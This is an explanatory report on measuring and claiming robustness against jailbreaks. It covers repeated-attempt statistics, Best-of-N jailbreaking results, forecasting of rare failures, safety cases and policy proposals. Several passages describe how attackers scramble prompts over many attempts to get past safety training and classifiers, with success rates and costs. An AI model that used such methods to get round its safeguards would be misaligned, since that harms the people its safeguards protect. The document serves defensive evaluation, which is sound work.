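CaMeL and ROPE treat the user's request as trustworthy. That makes sense for prompt injection, but in a jailbreak the attacker writes the request. CaMeL's privileged model would base its plan on the hostile request, and the interpreter would protect that plan from interference. ROPE would accept a target's address because it came from the user.

Limits on actions can still stop some jailbreaks. To attack a company's network, a jailbroken agent has to connect to it, and a developer can block that connection in code. But if the agent writes the attack program as text, the user can run it on another computer, where the developer's limits don't apply.

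Often the user wants only the model's text, so the developer has no later step at which to intervene. Even for prompt injection, ROPE excludes attacks that cause harm through the agent's reply, such as by misleading the user. A developer can restrict who may use the model, but preventing dangerous answers to people with access still depends mainly on safety training and classifiers.

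## What a test result supports, and how to word a safety claim

Developers can sometimes prove that a limit written in code will hold, but for safety training and classifiers they have to rely on tests. A test usually produces a block rate, and how much protection that rate indicates depends largely on how many attempts a real attacker can make.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose a defense blocks each attempt 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

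1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a defense blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A simple script can make 300 attempts, so a 99% block rate by itself does little to stop someone who keeps trying.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of getting through. Suppose instead that the defense always blocks the same 99 requests out of 100 and never blocks the other one. The block rate is still 99%, but a blocked request will never get through, even if it is repeated 300 times. An attacker who needs one particular answer has a 1% chance of getting it, while an attacker who would accept any of the hundred is certain to succeed after trying them all.

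Real models fall in between. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and randomly scrambled letters, changed capitals and altered characters until the model gave a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, long out of date, answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 altered versions and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered half of the requests within 100 versions, which cost $9.

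If all the requests had been equally easy to get through, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have risen to 99.5% after 1,000. The actual rate was much lower even after 10,000, so some requests must have been far harder to get through than others. Multiplying an average block rate by itself for each attempt can therefore overstate how effective repeated attempts are, although they were still very effective here.

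The prompts that worked were also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues tried them again, they succeeded only about 20% of the time.

The grading method can change these results considerably. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated unchanged requests many times. The success rate was 100% when the grader only looked for typical refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model judged the answers, and an informal check by hand suggested 42%. Each extra attempt is another chance for an inaccurate grader to count a useless answer as a success. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by reviewing every apparent jailbreak by hand.

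### What a test with no successes rules out

Suppose a developer makes n independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives an upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, of approximately

3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who can try as often as the testers did.

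*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to tests of AI models. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, argues that such tests are useful for common failures but much too small for rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, can show that the failure rate is below 0.57%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a successful attack.

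Even these bounds are too optimistic if the prompts resemble one another. Suppose the 300 prompts consist of 12 groups, each with 25 rewordings of one idea. If a model blocks one wording, it will probably block the others in the group, so the later ones add less information. Statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 300 prompts are worth about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for a precise figure.

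An attacker who learns from each refusal causes a bigger problem, because the attempts are no longer independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if the attacker sends hundreds of prompts. If 20 testers work separately and all fail, the developer has 20 trials, and the upper bound on the share of similar campaigns that would succeed is about 14%.

Failed campaigns can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the testers are good at telling weak defenses from strong ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team breaks 85% of the acceptable models too, the same failure lowers the odds by only a third. To estimate these rates, the developer has to run the same kind of campaign on models already known to be weak or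 strong. Kaur found that developers almost never report this comparison.

No amount of testing can put an upper limit on the success rate of attacks that differ from those tested. Kaur found that prompts in two public test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test sets differ from real attacks. To apply a measured success rate to future attackers, a developer has to give a reason to think they will behave like the testers.

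### Predicting larger attacks from smaller tests

A developer may want to know what 10,000 attempts would achieve without paying to make them. Hughes and colleagues found that success rates rose along a fairly regular curve, which they approximated as

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When fitted to results from the first 1,000 attempts, the formula predicted text-attack success rates at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Its predictions were usually too low for very vulnerable models.

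Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the curve by giving each request its own chance of success. The easy requests fall early, and the hard ones hold out much longer. In their model, the share of requests that are still unbroken after N attempts is roughly

(share unbroken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

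where α describes how quickly the remaining requests fall. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the unbroken share fell from 59% after 100 attempts to 22% after 10,000, which gives an α of about 0.21. If the same pattern continued, about 8% would remain after a million attempts.

With 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so it underestimates how often a more persistent attacker will succeed.

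Feng and colleagues also found that which attack works best can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack program on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A developer who tested each attack only once would have wrongly concluded that the trained program was the greater threat.

Predictions far beyond the tested range are less certain. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that α rises slowly as attempts accumulate. If so, a developer who assumes a fixed α will underestimate attackers who can make a very large number of attempts. Biroli's model predicted results for 10,000 attempts using data from no more than 100. However, the tests used only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the text instead of changing the text itself.

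A developer tests perhaps a thousand queries before release, but users send millions afterward, and one of those may be much more likely to produce a harmful output than any query in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each test query's probability of producing a harmful output, even if the query didn't produce one in the test. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how high the probability will be for the worst query in a larger set.

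Suppose the worst query in a typical set of 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplied the logarithm by two thirds. Jones and colleagues assume that each further tenfold increase will do the same, which gives the worst query a predicted chance of 4.6% in 10,000 queries and 13% in 100,000. In practice, they fit a line through the ten highest results instead of using two points.

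When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring every useful answer would have required far more computation. They assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The forecasts are therefore better suited to predicting the risk from ordinary growth in use than from someone searching for a way past a new classifier.

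### How a safety case turns effort into risk

A block rate doesn't show how much harm a model is likely to cause. Engineers in other industries assess likely harm with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant whose knowledge could help an inexperienced attacker cause large-scale harm.

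Experts first write a set of requests that such an attacker would need the assistant to answer. Testers try to get the answers, and the developer records how long each tester needs for each additional answer. Account bans count as lost time, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around them.

The developer then estimates how many people attempt the harmful project each year, how long they are willing to spend on it and how much harm a success causes. Safeguards reduce the risk by making the project take longer, so some people give up. The developer calculates the expected harm with and without the assistant, and the difference must stay below a threshold chosen in advance.

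Testing continues after release. If the estimated risk is projected to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month as an example and say the right period depends on how quickly an attacker could do serious harm.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a similar five-step process. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all of this is enough. The institute recommends that outsiders collect some of the evidence or check it.

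### A small example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a year consider a certain kind of fraud. Everyone willing to put in enough hours succeeds, and each fraud costs its victims $100,000. The developer has decided that its model may add at most $2 million a year to the total harm.

| Situation | Hours needed for the fraud | People willing to spend that long |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the model | 250 | 10 |
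| Model without safeguards | 50 | 400 |
| Model with safeguards | 200 | 20 |
| Model after someone publishes a jailbreak | 60 | 350 |

With the safeguards in place, the model leads to ten additional frauds a year, which cost $1 million. The developer can release it.

This conclusion assumes that every attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. If someone publishes a working jailbreak once during the year, and the developer takes a month to notice and repair it, frauds occur during that month at a rate of 350 a year instead of 20, which adds about 27. The model's total contribution rises to about $3.75 million, nearly twice the limit. If the developer needs only a week, the total is about $1.6 million, which is within the limit.

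The classifier blocks the same share of attempts in both cases, so a developer who reports only a block rate omits the number that determines the result. The number of attackers also matters, but less, because doubling it would only double the harm.

The example exaggerates how quickly a jailbreak causes harm, because attackers need time to learn about it and finish their projects. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so fixing the jailbreak within a month was fast enough. They call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and the three-month figure depends on them.

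Developers shouldn't assume that a jailbroken model gives worse answers, and that each successful jailbreak therefore does less harm, unless they have measured the effect. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested this with 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. The more capable the model, the less the jailbreaks damaged its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all of them when allowed to reason at length. The study covers only one company's models.

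The safety case also depends on experts' judgment of whether the test requests are representative, how many people will attempt the harm and how much damage each success will do. Someone who disputes the conclusion can at least see which estimate to challenge, which they couldn't do if the developer had only stated that the safeguards are strong. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits OpenAI and Anthropic with decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse are robust, but not with a complete safety case.

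### What to say instead of "patched"

A claim about a fix should be specific enough that readers can tell what would prove it wrong. Suppose the developer of the school's tutoring assistant has retrained its classifier to stop pupils from getting homework answers through plays. The developer could replace the announcement "the jailbreak has been patched" with the following statement.

| Part of the claim | What the developer states |
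|---|---|
| System version | Assistant 4.2 with classifier 9, on the website and in the phone app |
| Forbidden outcome | The assistant gives a finished homework answer inside a play, story or other fiction. |
| Attacker's access and budget | A pupil with an ordinary account, no access to the classifier's scores and up to six hours to spend |
| Fixed test | 2 of 600 new variations got through. If they are independent and typical of what pupils will try, the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. |
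| Adaptive test | 1 of 5 testers, working separately, got an answer within six hours. |
| False positives | The classifier blocked 12 of 2,000 harmless requests for fiction, up from 5 before the change. |
| Date of the tests | December 1, 2026 |
| Events that void the claim | A change to the model, classifier or threshold; a new feature such as file uploads; a published prompt that works |
| Repair time | The developer will investigate a new report within a day. If it has no fix within a week, it will turn off fiction in homework sessions. |

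A one-sentence version could read: "On December 1, version 4.2 blocked 598 of 600 new variations, but one of five testers still got an answer within six hours." This result supports a claim of a technique fix, but it gives no reason to think that a determined pupil will fail. With only five testers, the true share who could succeed might be as high as two thirds.

A safety claim should define the forbidden outcome precisely, because that definition determines what counts as a failure. In a published safeguards plan, Anthropic says it is most concerned about universal jailbreaks that extract "detailed, accurate, and comprehensive" information for most questions in a field. A developer that also makes claims about narrower jailbreaks should report how many the testers found.

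A safety claim also has to specify what the testers counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The report listed 4 failures among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers could work out how many prompts sometimes failed, but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

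A safety claim can become invalid even if the developer changes nothing. The AI Security Institute lists outside developments that can change what users get from a model, including new ways around safeguards and new software for building agents. For the tutoring assistant, a browser extension that automatically rewrites blocked questions would make the six-hour budget out of date.

For a claim about a limit enforced in code, the developer should instead state the assumptions behind the guarantee, such as the correctness of the code that checks addresses, and list the routes the guarantee covers; a block rate would add little.

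### Whether to release a model that someone will jailbreak

Even a carefully worded claim leaves open how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, took up the second question while Fable 5 was still suspended. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) accepts that all models are vulnerable in principle and makes four proposals for the US government:

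- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.
- The two agencies would run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, share the results within government and decide when the public can learn about it.
- They would rate each jailbreak on how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works in long agent tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain it.
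- The government would match its response to that rating. Responses range from a repair of the one jailbreak to identity checks for users or the end of public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their own security.

Such a process would have helped in June, because officials could have tested the reported bypass on other models before acting. But CNAS doesn't say what rating would justify removing a model from the market, the most contentious decision in the dispute. Giving officials control over disclosure could also make it harder for outsiders to learn that a fix has failed.

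Anthropic has since promised some of what CNAS proposes. It said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing and set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These promises could speed up repairs, but they are voluntary.

Developers generally don't claim that their safeguards are complete. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how its members decide whether to release a model. They test the safeguards, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given how people will use the model and what other risks exist.

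A stricter view is that if a failure would be catastrophic and nobody can guarantee the safeguards, the developer shouldn't release the model. The administration official came close to this view when complaining that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing a jailbreak could happen. Some policy proposals also put the burden of proof on the developer, but don't require a guarantee. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* says companies should be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards they committed to are not in place. Chan and Anderljung's response to draft US guidance, *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, calls for developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case before deployment.

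The case for the strict view is that a low average success rate offers little reassurance when one success could kill a large number of people. A low enough rate is also hard to demonstrate. If even one success in a million attempts is too many, the developer would need about three million independent attempts without a success to rule out a higher rate, and the result still wouldn't cover new attack methods.

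Anthropic's main reply is that requiring perfect resistance would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against requiring it of every model, but a weaker one against requiring it only where failure would be catastrophic. Anthropic also says that holding Fable 5 back until its biology safeguards were better would have delayed the model's benefits by weeks or months. Avoiding a catastrophe would be worth a delay of a few months, though the broad classifier that Fable 5 had at launch reduced the danger in the meantime.

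Clymer and colleagues offer a better reply, because their method can justify a release without a guarantee. The developer has to show that attacks would take long enough, and that it would repair new jailbreaks quickly enough, to keep the expected harm below the threshold. But they concede that this is difficult when an attacker can do serious damage with a few requests or within a few days. The safeguards would then have to work the first time, because a repair would come too late. If the harm would also be catastrophic, their rule against releasing a model above the threshold leads to much the same result as the strict view.

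A developer can keep such a model from the public but still give selected partners access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This reduces the number of possible attackers instead of relying on a classifier to stop them. A developer can also try to remove the dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may supply the missing information in a prompt. It also warns that biology needed for vaccines can help someone modify a pathogen.
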